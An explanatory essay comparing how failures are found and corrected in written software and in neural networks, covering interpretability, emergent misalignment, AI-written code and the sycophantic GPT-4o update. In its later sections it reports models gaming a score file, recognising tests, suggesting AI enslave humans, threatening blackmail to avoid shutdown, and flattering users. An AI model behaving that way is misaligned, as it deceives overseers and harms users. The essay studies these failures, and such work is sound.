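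Duplicate findings can also help estimate the total number of faults. If two independent searches each find 100 faults and have 50 in common, each search has probably found about half, so there are about 200 in total. If they have only one in common, there may be about 10,000. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670, by VulnCheck's count. This might mean that people are running out of faults that current tools can find. It might also mean that similar tools find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones, much as Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes. In that case, the calculation would underestimate the total.

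Meanwhile, programmers keep adding bugs. Qu's data include 11,090 that Linux developers introduced in 2022, or about 30 a day, counting only those that people have found and tagged. To make progress, developers have to find and fix bugs faster than they add them. AI has probably solved much of the problem of finding bugs, but not yet that of repairing them.

### Reducing what an attacker can reach

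Anthropic has since argued that hunting for individual vulnerabilities never guarantees security. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes Anthropic's alternative of restricting access to code that people don't need. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, people who hadn't logged in could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. The developers changed this, and in version 10.6 some 20 percent of the code is no longer reachable without logging in.

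Closing off part of a program to strangers protects against unknown faults in that code, including any that attackers have already found. Like an interlock, it works without anyone knowing what the faults are. But people need to know which parts can safely be closed off, and some code has to stay open to strangers, such as the code that checks their passwords.

### Proving that faults are absent

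A stricter approach is to prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this for a small operating-system kernel in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). They wrote a precise specification and a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code always follows it. If the proof's assumptions hold, whole classes of fault are impossible, including many of the memory errors that attackers commonly use.

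This proof is about as close as anyone has come to understanding a whole operating-system kernel. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. At the same rate, proving Linux's 31 million lines correct would take more than 70,000 person-years, and developers would have changed much of the code long before anyone finished.

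The original proof also holds only if the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code work correctly. It didn't cover how long operations take, so it couldn't have ruled out a timing leak like the one in Yudkowsky's imaginary password machine. And a proof can't show whether people have specified the right thing.

CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof, has also done well against a deliberate search for bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random programs and checked whether compilers translated them correctly. They found more than 325 bugs, including some in every compiler they tested, but CompCert's were in parts that the proof didn't cover. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case in which the proved part produced wrong code, so that part, at least, seems to have no such faults left.

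Nobody has a comparable proof for the safeguards meant to stop language models from helping with dangerous requests. Determined attackers have generally found ways around these safeguards, although developers have made some of them much harder to defeat.

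## How trained neural networks differ from written software

Klein and colleagues could prove properties of the seL4 kernel because people had written every line of it for purposes they could state, whereas nobody wrote the weights of a language model. Whether methods that work on software will also work on neural networks depends on how much this and other differences matter.

### Whether anyone understands a laptop

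In 2020, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, in *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, wanted developers to be able to inspect a powerful AI system before using it and tell whether it could cause human extinction, or might try to. That would require understanding its internal mechanism. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this seemed incredibly difficult, because even with a lot of training in computer science, he didn't think he understood a laptop at that level. Laptops, unlike neural networks, are designed so that other people can understand them and are explained in good teaching material.

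Filan answered that laptop makers do understand laptops in the sense he meant. Some engineers understand the logic gates. Others understand the larger parts built from those gates, and need only assume that a gate occasionally fails at random. Shah agreed that laptop makers have this part-by-part understanding, and dropped the example.

Another participant pointed out that laptops didn't fall out of the sky, because engineers developed them over many years. Shah thought networks were different, because developers usually train a whole network at once and then try to understand the result. They could instead train small networks, understand each one and combine them into larger ones, but he expected this to make them much less competitive. If he is right, the main problem is that researchers have to work out the parts of a network after it is built, rather than its size. Engineers already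 understood the parts of a laptop when they built it.

### Weights that nobody wrote

A programmer adds a line of code for a reason and can explain that reason to a reviewer. Linux maintainers rely on these explanations when they judge a change, and Level A certification for aviation software requires developers to trace code to a requirement. In a neural network, training adjusts a weight only because the adjustment slightly improves a prediction.

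People understand how they train a neural network. Gyges notes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that somebody has to write down the arithmetic, the training method and the objective, or there would be no network. But nobody knows in advance what the training will put into the weights. People normally reverse-engineer a machine because its makers won't tell them how it works, but the makers of a neural network have to reverse-engineer it themselves.

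People also forget what old code is for. A bank may have a rule about withdrawals that nobody can explain, and staff at Knight Capital had forgotten what would happen if the Power Peg code ran. But the programmers who wrote that code had reasons, and the text often helps a reader recover them, for instance through a variable named "withdrawals". A neural network weight of 0.0137 offers no such clue. This seems to be a difference in kind, because nobody ever had a reason for choosing that value.

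### Five features in two dimensions

Programmers divide large programs into modules with interfaces, such as file systems and network drivers. A language model has layers, but they all read from and write to the same long list of numbers, called the residual stream. (The tasks in the Therac-25's program also shared memory, which is how an edit in one could go unnoticed in another.)

Not every number in a network stands for one thing. Researchers use the word "feature" for something a network detects, such as a text being in French or mentioning a bridge. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store more features than they had neurons. When features were rare enough, the networks stored five of them in two dimensions by arranging them like the corners of a pentagon. Features that overlap in this way, sharing neurons, are said to be in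 superposition.

Suppose a network represents five features, A to E, as arrows from the centre of a circle, each 72 degrees from the next. Two neurons record a point's horizontal and vertical position, and the network measures each feature by how far the point lies along its arrow. If only A is present, the point is at the tip of A's arrow, and the measurements are 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. If the next layer ignores everything below 0.4, it correctly detects only A.

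If A and C are both present, they partly cancel out. Each measures only 0.19, while B, which lies between them, measures 0.62. The next layer therefore misses A and C and detects B, which is absent. Such errors are infrequent if two features rarely occur together, so superposition is an efficient way to store rare features.

The work of understanding a neural network is hard to divide up by neuron. A neuron may take part in many unrelated features, so no maintainer could take charge of one neuron and explain what it is for. Neurons are also hard to test separately, because each one's effect depends on what the others are doing.

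Researchers can partly undo superposition by training a second network to represent the first one's activity as a short list of features. Gyges recounts that Anthropic found a feature in its Claude model that was active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers forced the feature to a high value, the model brought up the bridge whether or not it made sense. The feature therefore had a recognisable function, even though it didn't correspond to any one neuron.

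Written software can also lose its structure, as the compiler in Naur's first case did. Networks and code therefore differ in degree here, but the difference is large, because researchers have to discover a network's parts and may not know which ones they have missed.

### Judging answers without a specification

Aviation's tests, Aspirator's search for bad error handling and proofs like seL4's all check code against some statement of what it should do. No such statement exists for most of what people ask of a language model. For example, nobody can write down what makes a letter of condolence good in every case.

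Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that no set of readable rules could fully describe a language model. Such rules would amount to an expert system, a program that follows rules collected from human experts, and language models can do much more than expert systems ever could.

The argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. The expert systems of the 1980s contained the rules that people managed to write down, and a complete description of a modern model could be far longer than any of those systems. But people use language models mainly for tasks whose rules they can't write down, since otherwise they would often write an ordinary program. They can't have a complete specification for those tasks.

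People can still judge a network's answers one at a time, often with the help of another model. Researchers who study misbehaviour commonly have a judge model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, which is roughly how harmless the answer's intentions seem. They count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that his judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so the misalignment rate depended mostly on how often the judge gave one particular score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes other work which found that the rate for the same answers shifts substantially with the judge and the threshold.

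This too is a difference of degree. Linux has no complete specification either, and its developers partly rely on a list of regressions instead. Companies can similarly check a new model for regressions against the previous one. They can also specify a few things exactly, such as which accounts a model may draw on, and enforce those limits from outside the model.

### Six thousand coding tasks

Engineers like small changes because they can check what those changes affect. The usual way to make a small change to a language model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a limited set of examples.

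Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. According to the summary in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as one would expect. But it also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. For example, when the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. They called this behaviour emergent misalignment.

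The 20 percent came from eight questions that the researchers had selected. Nadaf notes that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code didn't produce the effect. Most of the effect also disappeared when Betley and colleagues used nearly identical vulnerable code with requests that presented it as material for a security course, so the insecure code alone can't explain the result.

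One explanation for why training a model on insecure code changes its behaviour on other subjects is that the model learns to imitate the code's author. Somebody who quietly gives people vulnerable code is probably malicious in other ways, and the model would imitate that person on every subject. A rival explanation is that the adjustments that make the model write insecure code also happen to affect its other behaviour.

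Nadaf tested these explanations on a model with 14 billion weights. Before any fine-tuning, he had it read identical answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and one as cautious. The differences in its internal values were largely the same across four unrelated subjects. He then blocked those differences throughout fine-tuning, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to none. Blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. When he added the differences to the original model, up to 45.4 percent of its answers were misaligned.

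This is good evidence that the model already had some representation of a reckless speaker for the training to use. But it comes from one researcher and one model, and the blocking also prevented the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, so it didn't keep the change local. When Nadaf trained the same model on Betley's data, the result for insecure code was, if anything, the reverse of the original. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on the insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time after training on the educational version.

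Other researchers have searched training data for the origin of such representations, much as Linux developers look for the change that introduced a bug. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found individual features that could make up to 62 percent of a model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training models on question-and-answer pairs made from this content reliably made them misaligned, but training on the documents themselves did not. So the documents may be part of the origin, but they don't yet identify the cause as precisely as a faulty commit would.

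Some researchers doubt that personas explain much. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues against explaining emergent misalignment by treating models as people, and favours studying how training examples generalise. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery depended on the lengths of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

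By November 2026, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, researchers had found emergent misalignment in models of many families and sizes, but the reason for it "remains contested". A small change to a model's weights can have large effects, since emergent misalignment can appear even when fine-tuning adds only a single "rank-1" adapter, which is about as small as such changes get. In a 5,000-by-5,000 table of weights, a rank-1 change means choosing 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

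Ten years earlier, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, described a milder form of this problem as the principle that "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a model predicts ice-cream sales from two thermometers and gives each half the weight. If one breaks and the engineers retrain the model without it, the other gets all the weight, so its influence doubles even though nobody touched it. In a model with thousands of inputs, removing one may change how the model uses many of the others.

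A small change to ordinary software can also do damage far from where it was made. Cloudflare brought down much of its network by improving its database permissions. But its engineers could trace the damage step by step afterwards, and someone who had read all of the code could have predicted it. Reading GPT-4o's weights would not have let anyone predict emergent misalignment, and checking that the 6,000 examples were all about code would have been falsely reassuring. The difference is still one of degree, but it makes the usual method of repairing one fault at a time much less dependable.

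### What interpretability can now show

In 2020, Shah estimated that researchers had spent about ten person-years, worth perhaps $2.5 million, trying to understand one image classifier that cost about $50 to train. By that estimate, the effort had cost 50,000 times as much as the training, and it wasn't finished. Filan expected later efforts to cost less, because people would have learned what to look for.

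In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method called circuit tracing, which draws a diagram of the features that lead a model from a prompt to its answer. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed a feature for Texas leading to the answer, Austin. Replacing that feature with one for California made the model answer Sacramento. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that the diagrams gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

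Anthropic published a cheaper method in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This method, the Jacobian lens, finds words that a model is ready to say but may never say. Let h be the list of numbers in the residual stream at some layer. A small change to h would change the final layer's numbers, h_final, which determine the model's next word. The researchers measured this effect on a thousand prompts and took the average:

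J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

To use the lens on a new prompt, they multiply its h by J and have the model convert the result into words as usual. This gives a ranked list of words that h tends to make the model output, immediately or later. Averaging over many prompts separates what the model could write about from what it happens to be writing for one prompt.

In examples from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the list included "ERROR" when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had mentioned, and "spider" when it had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. This shows that the model was using the pattern, since editing a by-product wouldn't have changed the answer.

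Edits of this kind can be fairly local. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

The lens can also reveal misbehaviour. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the list as the model typed the false numbers. Researchers had trained another model to have a hidden aim, exploiting biases in the system that scored its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a version without the hidden aim.

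These results are impressive, but in the hidden-aim case the researchers had planted the fault themselves and knew which words to count. Someone looking for an unknown fault would have to notice the right words among many others. According to Anthropic, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has reproduced some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights.

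The paper also describes the method's limits. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or part of a word). It produces a list of concepts without showing how they relate, and the researchers cannot make sense of some lists. It finds little in about the first third of the layers. Anthropic estimates that the patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and much of a model's automatic behavior does not depend on them. A harmful habit might not depend on them either if training had reinforced it enough. The researchers therefore do not claim that monitoring these patterns would catch every dangerous plan.

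The lens can alert people to a problem, but it explains less than ordinary debugging does. After the 2025 outage, AWS's engineers could point to code that departed from the design and show how it caused the failure. People who see "manipulation" in the lens's list know to look closer, but the list doesn't show them why training produced that behaviour or which weights to change.

Anthropic has tried one kind of repair based on the lens. It trained a model to give principled answers when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect, but did not train it on the task itself. The model then behaved less deceptively in uninterrupted tasks. When the researchers switched off patterns for words related to ethics, the model's score on a deception test rose from 0.05 to 0.23, reversing part of the improvement. Those patterns evidently account for some of the repair's effect. The researchers don't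 know what accounts for the rest, though programmers are sometimes in that position too. Networks are still much harder to diagnose than code, but the difference is one of degree and has been shrinking.

### Models that recognise tests

People learn little from counting a system's failures if it behaves well only during tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training models not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from users. The training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. They couldn't rule out that the awareness explained part of the improvement.

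Anthropic later studied the same problem by looking inside a model. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Some earlier models threatened to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns for such words and ran the test again, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

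This result makes the original perfect score weak evidence that the model would behave well outside tests. It doesn't show how often the model would blackmail anyone in a real office, because switching off patterns inside a model may affect more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

Written software can cheat on tests as well. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut emissions during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the law allowed. But people at Volkswagen had to decide to do this and write the code for it. A language model can come to recognise tests without anybody intending it, because it has learned what tests look like. This seems to be the other difference in kind, because testers of ordinary software can usually assume that a program won't behave better during a test unless somebody has made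 it do so.

Developers can respond by making tests more like real use, and the lens gives them another way to check whether a model suspected it was being tested. But testers still can't reproduce some conditions. Filan's example was a system that might behave differently once it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. Testers can set a payroll program's clock to 29 February, but they couldn't show the system factors that nobody knew.

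### Identical copies

Trained networks and written software are exposed to common-cause failure in much the same way. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a prompt that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest, and thousands of systems could fail at once. Similarly, the millions of machines that crashed in July 2024 were running the same CrowdStrike code, and the four generator control units in a Boeing 787 could have failed together because they had the same counter.

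The contrast is greater with the people whose work models may take over. Suppose a fraudulent invoice would fool one clerk in a hundred. A firm with 1,000 clerks can expect it to fool about ten of them, and the others may raise the alarm. Now suppose the firm replaces the clerks with 1,000 copies of a model, and the invoice has a one in a hundred chance of fooling that model. The expected number fooled is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that the invoice fools none of the copies and a 1% chance that it fools all 1,000.

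The firm could use several different models, or rely on the randomness in how a model chooses its words. Randomness helps if a copy makes a mistake only occasionally, but not if the mistake is consistent. Different models may also share faults. The programs that Ron and colleagues collected from agents based on 23 models failed together far more often than they would by chance, and emergent misalignment occurred in both GPT-4o and an Alibaba model.

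### Damage and repair

Neural networks also tolerate small changes better than code does. Changing one character in a program can stop it from running, but changing one weight in a network usually has little effect. To save memory, engineers often round each weight from 16 bits to 4, which leaves it 16 possible values instead of 65,536, and the model usually works almost as well as before. Quanta Magazine reports that some models contain several independent groups of components that do exactly the same thing. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate.

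This supports the idea that a network could have more faults than a program and still fail less often by chance. But the same tolerance also makes networks harder to diagnose and repair, because a network that can compensate for accidental damage may also compensate for a correction. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers can have strong evidence that a fact is in one part of a model and still change it by altering another part. Nadaf tried three ways of editing a model's weights after training to remove a misaligned tendency, and none worked. In one case, about 97 percent of the pattern that carried the tendency formed again in the space he had cleared.

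### Running it again

Researchers can read and change a network's internal values, but programmers can do the same with ordinary programs, so this is a smaller advantage over code than people sometimes suggest. A more important advantage is that a network's calculation for one prompt is self-contained. With the same weights, prompt and random choices, it should produce the same answer every time, and researchers can repeat it with a single change.

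AECL's engineers spent a day trying to reproduce the first overdose at Tyler and failed, because it depended on timing. In principle, rerunning a saved prompt should reproduce a network's answer, but servers that handle many requests together may add numbers in a different order, and the small rounding differences sometimes lead to a different word. When a model sends emails or buys things, people can replay its calculations, but they can replay the outside world's responses only if they recorded them.

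Networks are also easy to test many times. TSB had one real chance to move its customers to the new platform, while a company can give thousands of copies of a model the same task before any customer uses the model. Because a model's answers vary, the company can also estimate how likely a bad answer is before one occurs, as Jones and colleagues did. This makes the counting methods from software easier to apply to networks, but it doesn't help with situations that the testers can't imitate.

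### Reasoning in words

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may mention a plan that nobody foresaw, whereas a log in ordinary software records only the events that a programmer thought to record. OpenAI and Apollo noticed, for example, that their models' reasoning often mentioned the possibility of being tested. People can read this text without being able to interpret the model's weights, and a program can search millions of pages of it for warning signs.

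The text a model writes about how it reached an answer can be incomplete or wrong. Gyges describes a model that said it had added two numbers by carrying digits, as schools teach, but researchers found a different procedure in its internal values. Researchers can also use the Jacobian lens to find steps that never appear in the text, such as the spider in the question about legs.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this advantage had weakened. Programmers decide what an ordinary log records, and it keeps recording the same events until somebody changes it. But any further training may change how much of its reasoning a language model writes down, whether or not anybody intended that.

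## Code written by AI systems

Language models now write ordinary software. People can read this code line by line, unlike a network's weights, but often nobody does. A programmer describes a change, a model writes it, the tests pass, and the change goes into use.

Code written by AI systems provides a natural experiment on how much software's success has depended on people understanding it. When people wrote the code, whoever wrote a part had to work out what it should do, so someone had understood each part that was tested. AI systems are starting to produce tested code that no person has understood. If this code turns out to be as reliable as older code, testing was probably the main reason the older code worked. If it fails more often, or nobody can repair it, people's understanding mattered.

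The comparison with neural networks is still imperfect because people can read AI-written code after it fails. At best, the comparison can show that nobody needs to understand a program beforehand.

### Eleven days in May

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. If they forget to release some memory, the program slowly uses up more and more. If they release it too early, the program may crash. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes.

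Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate them. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral witness.) The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate common patterns, and the model turned this into a guide.
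2. For each of 1,448 files, one copy of the model wrote a Rust version. Two other copies looked for mistakes in it, with instructions to assume that it was wrong.
3. More copies fixed the compiler's complaints and then the failing tests, until every test passed on every platform.

At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once. When they kept making the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed their instructions and left the code to them. The finished change added just over a million lines. Reading them at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 35 days.

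The tests mostly replaced that reading. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both the old version and the new one. On Linux, there were 60,624 tests containing about 1.4 million separate checks, and Sumner says he skipped and deleted none. The old code also served as a very detailed specification, and few new programs start with such a specification or a comparable set of tests.

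Sumner also compared a lot of the Rust with the Zig himself. He says the two are so similar that anyone who understands the old code understands the new. In Naur's terms, the team kept its theory of the program, so the port, though impressive, is only weak evidence about code that nobody has ever understood.

### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line added a file to a list and checked the result. The translation put both steps inside a Rust command that the compiler leaves out of released versions, so the debugging version worked but the released version never added the file.

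Another mistake would have been easier for a reader to catch. Bun keeps a list of long file names, which originally had room for 8.4 million. The model reduced this to 270,272 with a value that it labeled as temporary in a comment. The tests could pass without anyone replacing the value, but some real projects reached the limit, which triggered an old bug that the model had copied from the Zig code. Rust made the failure less dangerous by stopping the program before it could write outside its own memory.

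Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and has fallen out with Sumner, objects to relying on the tests at all. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why the old version had so many bugs if its tests could catch everything. This is a good argument against the claim that the tests show the new code has no bugs, but it is weaker against the port itself, which only had to be about as good as the old version.

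In some ways the Rust version seems to be better than the old one. The database company Prisma ran a script that made the old version use more than 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds. The Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside its programming tool, Claude Code, in June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code.

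The first stable release in Rust, version 1.4, followed in August. The release notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), list 202 fixed issues, including at least five that version 1.4.0 had introduced. Version 1.4.2 then fixed two that 1.4.1 had introduced, according to Bun. It isn't clear how many of these faults came from the port, because Bun also added many features in version 1.4. It is also early to judge the port, because bugs in Linux last 2.1 years on average before somebody fixes them, and the Rust version has been out for only a few months.

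### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year by using AI. A pull request is a proposed change, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

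The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-written. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, and accounted for other trends by using developers whose AI use hadn't changed as a comparison group. The study's cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5.

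Quality didn't obviously suffer. Developers merged 85 percent of pull requests, down from 91 percent. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code.

But people were looking at much less of the code:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
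|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests also roughly tripled, so the number with no human review grew about ninefold. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, the corresponding numbers were 310 and about 99.

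This makes the stable merge rate less reassuring, since reviewers who approve changes without reading them will merge nearly everything. Reversals are better evidence, but developers can reverse a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault. A count of reversals over a few months would miss most faults of the rare kind that Adams found in IBM's products. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and difficulties in maintaining the code. They also found that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than new features, but couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones.

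Adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in parts of the codebase created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older parts, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. Perhaps changes to old code depend more on knowledge that isn't in the code itself, as Naur would have expected. But the newer code also used more modern technology, so the difference may not be due to age.

Figures from one company that was unusually keen on AI can't establish what is typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By the end of the period studied, 17 percent of pull requests had traceable signs of AI use, and the true share may be higher because AI use doesn't always leave a trace. People typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a gap of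 about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when contributors were weighted differently, so this is weaker evidence of a decline than the company's figures.

Approval speed isn't enough to tell whether people are reading the code. At the company, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that AI agents' changes merged faster on average than people's, possibly because the agents had narrower tasks.

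Automated reviewers can replace some human reading. In the Bun port, they caught mistakes that had passed the compiler, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. But if the same kind of model writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the author, which would be a common-cause failure.

### Cognitive debt

Programmers take on technical debt when they write code quickly and leave the tidying for later. The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey has added the terms cognitive debt, roughly the understanding that a team fails to build as its code grows, and intent debt, the reasons that nobody writes down.

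Suppose an AI adds a rule to a shop's website that holds orders over £500 for an hour before dispatch. The tests pass and nobody asks why the rule is there. Two years later, customers complain about slow deliveries. A programmer can find the rule in minutes, but can't tell whether it prevents fraud or was a mistake. Asking an AI may not help. A commenter on Surfing Complexity worries that models offer only plausible-sounding explanations for code they have already produced. The programmer can run the code to check an explanation of what it does, but that won't show what the shop wanted.

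The evidence on whether this debt is growing is mixed. He and his colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that AI assistance weakens developers' understanding of code and their sense of owning it. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI, and which found no sign that this code was harder to maintain. But people had helped write it, so the experiment can't show how developers would manage with code that nobody had thought through.

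### A kernel in 38 minutes

In June 2026, the security researcher Matt Suiche reported in *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* that Claude Fable 5 had written a small kernel resembling the one in Windows. He says the kernel had about 5,100 lines of Rust, started up in an emulator and passed its 14 built-in tests. It couldn't yet run any outside program. Reading the code at one line per second would take about 85 minutes, more than twice as long as the model took to write it.

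Starting up and passing 14 tests is a long way from being trustworthy. A kernel switches between tasks at unpredictable moments, so it may contain race conditions like the one in the Therac-25. If two tasks have n steps each, the number of possible orders is

(2n)! / (n! × n!)

Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders. With twenty steps each, there are about 138 billion, and each run tries only one. When Suiche asked what to do next, the model itself suggested loom, a tool that works through the possible orders systematically, and Miri, which detects misuse of memory that an emulator would miss.

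Over the next eight days, mostly with another Claude model, Suiche extended the kernel until it could run some unmodified Windows drivers and a few small Microsoft programs. These are more convincing tests than ones the kernel's author chose, because other people wrote those programs for the real Windows.

Tests can't rule out rare faults. A mathematical proof would be stronger, but at the rate of the seL4 project, proving 5,100 lines correct would take about 12 person-years. Suiche thinks checking code has fallen behind writing it, and that people shouldn't put code of "unknown correctness" at the base of a system. He adds that people also have to be able to patch the kernel, and that somebody has to answer for its faults.

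### What a few years of data would show

Tools might eventually replace much of the human understanding. Rust already removes many memory faults without anybody having to find them. AI could write programs along with proofs that they meet their specifications, and a small checking program could verify every step of each proof. People would then need to understand only the specification and the checker, and wouldn't have to trust the AI. This seems plausible for kernels and encryption, where people can say exactly what they want, but less so for the shop's dispatch rule.

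Or failures might rise once nobody can diagnose the parts. This could take years to show, since Naur's dead programs go on working until somebody has to change them. The two views predict different things:

| Measure | If tools can replace understanding | If people still need to understand the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Serious outages per hour of use | Steady or falling | Rising after a delay |
| Time taken to find a cause | Steady or falling | Rising, mostly in code that nobody has read |
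| Repairs that cause new failures | No more common | More common |
| Cost of changing five-year-old AI-written code | Similar to other code of that age | Higher, until teams give up and rewrite it |

One company's records won't be enough to show whether AI-written code increases outages. Suppose a company has four serious outages a year and AI-written code raises this to six. Over n years before the change and n years after, the expected difference is 2n outages, while chance alone typically produces a difference of about √(10n). The expected difference is twice the chance difference only when n reaches ten. Fifty similar companies that pooled their records could get the same amount of evidence from less than three months on each side of the change, though they would still have to wait for slower faults to appear.

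AI is also getting better at finding the causes of failures. If repair times fall for that reason, something still has to understand the faulty part, but it needn't be a person. That would help with software, but much less with neural networks unless AI also learns to explain their weights.

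## Whether failures of AI systems can be survived and corrected

Banks and online services survive many failures because they can recover from them. To recover from a failure of an AI system, people have to notice it and keep it from spreading while they can still act, then find the cause and correct it without breaking something else. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two failures, one of which was much easier to recover from than the other.

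### A flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

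By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It could do this without knowing which weights produced the flattery because it still had the old ones.

The checks before the release had worked less well. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, much as an online service tries new code on a few servers, and those users seemed to like it. People often enjoy flattery, so their approval was a poor way to detect excessive flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave the favorable metrics more weight than the testers' concerns.

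OpenAI's explanation was tentative. The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened another reward that had been limiting sycophancy. This hypothesis about the training is plausible, but nobody had traced the flattery to anything in the weights. Testing it properly could require training many versions of the model. If five changes might matter only in combination, trying every combination would take 2⁵ = 32 versions.

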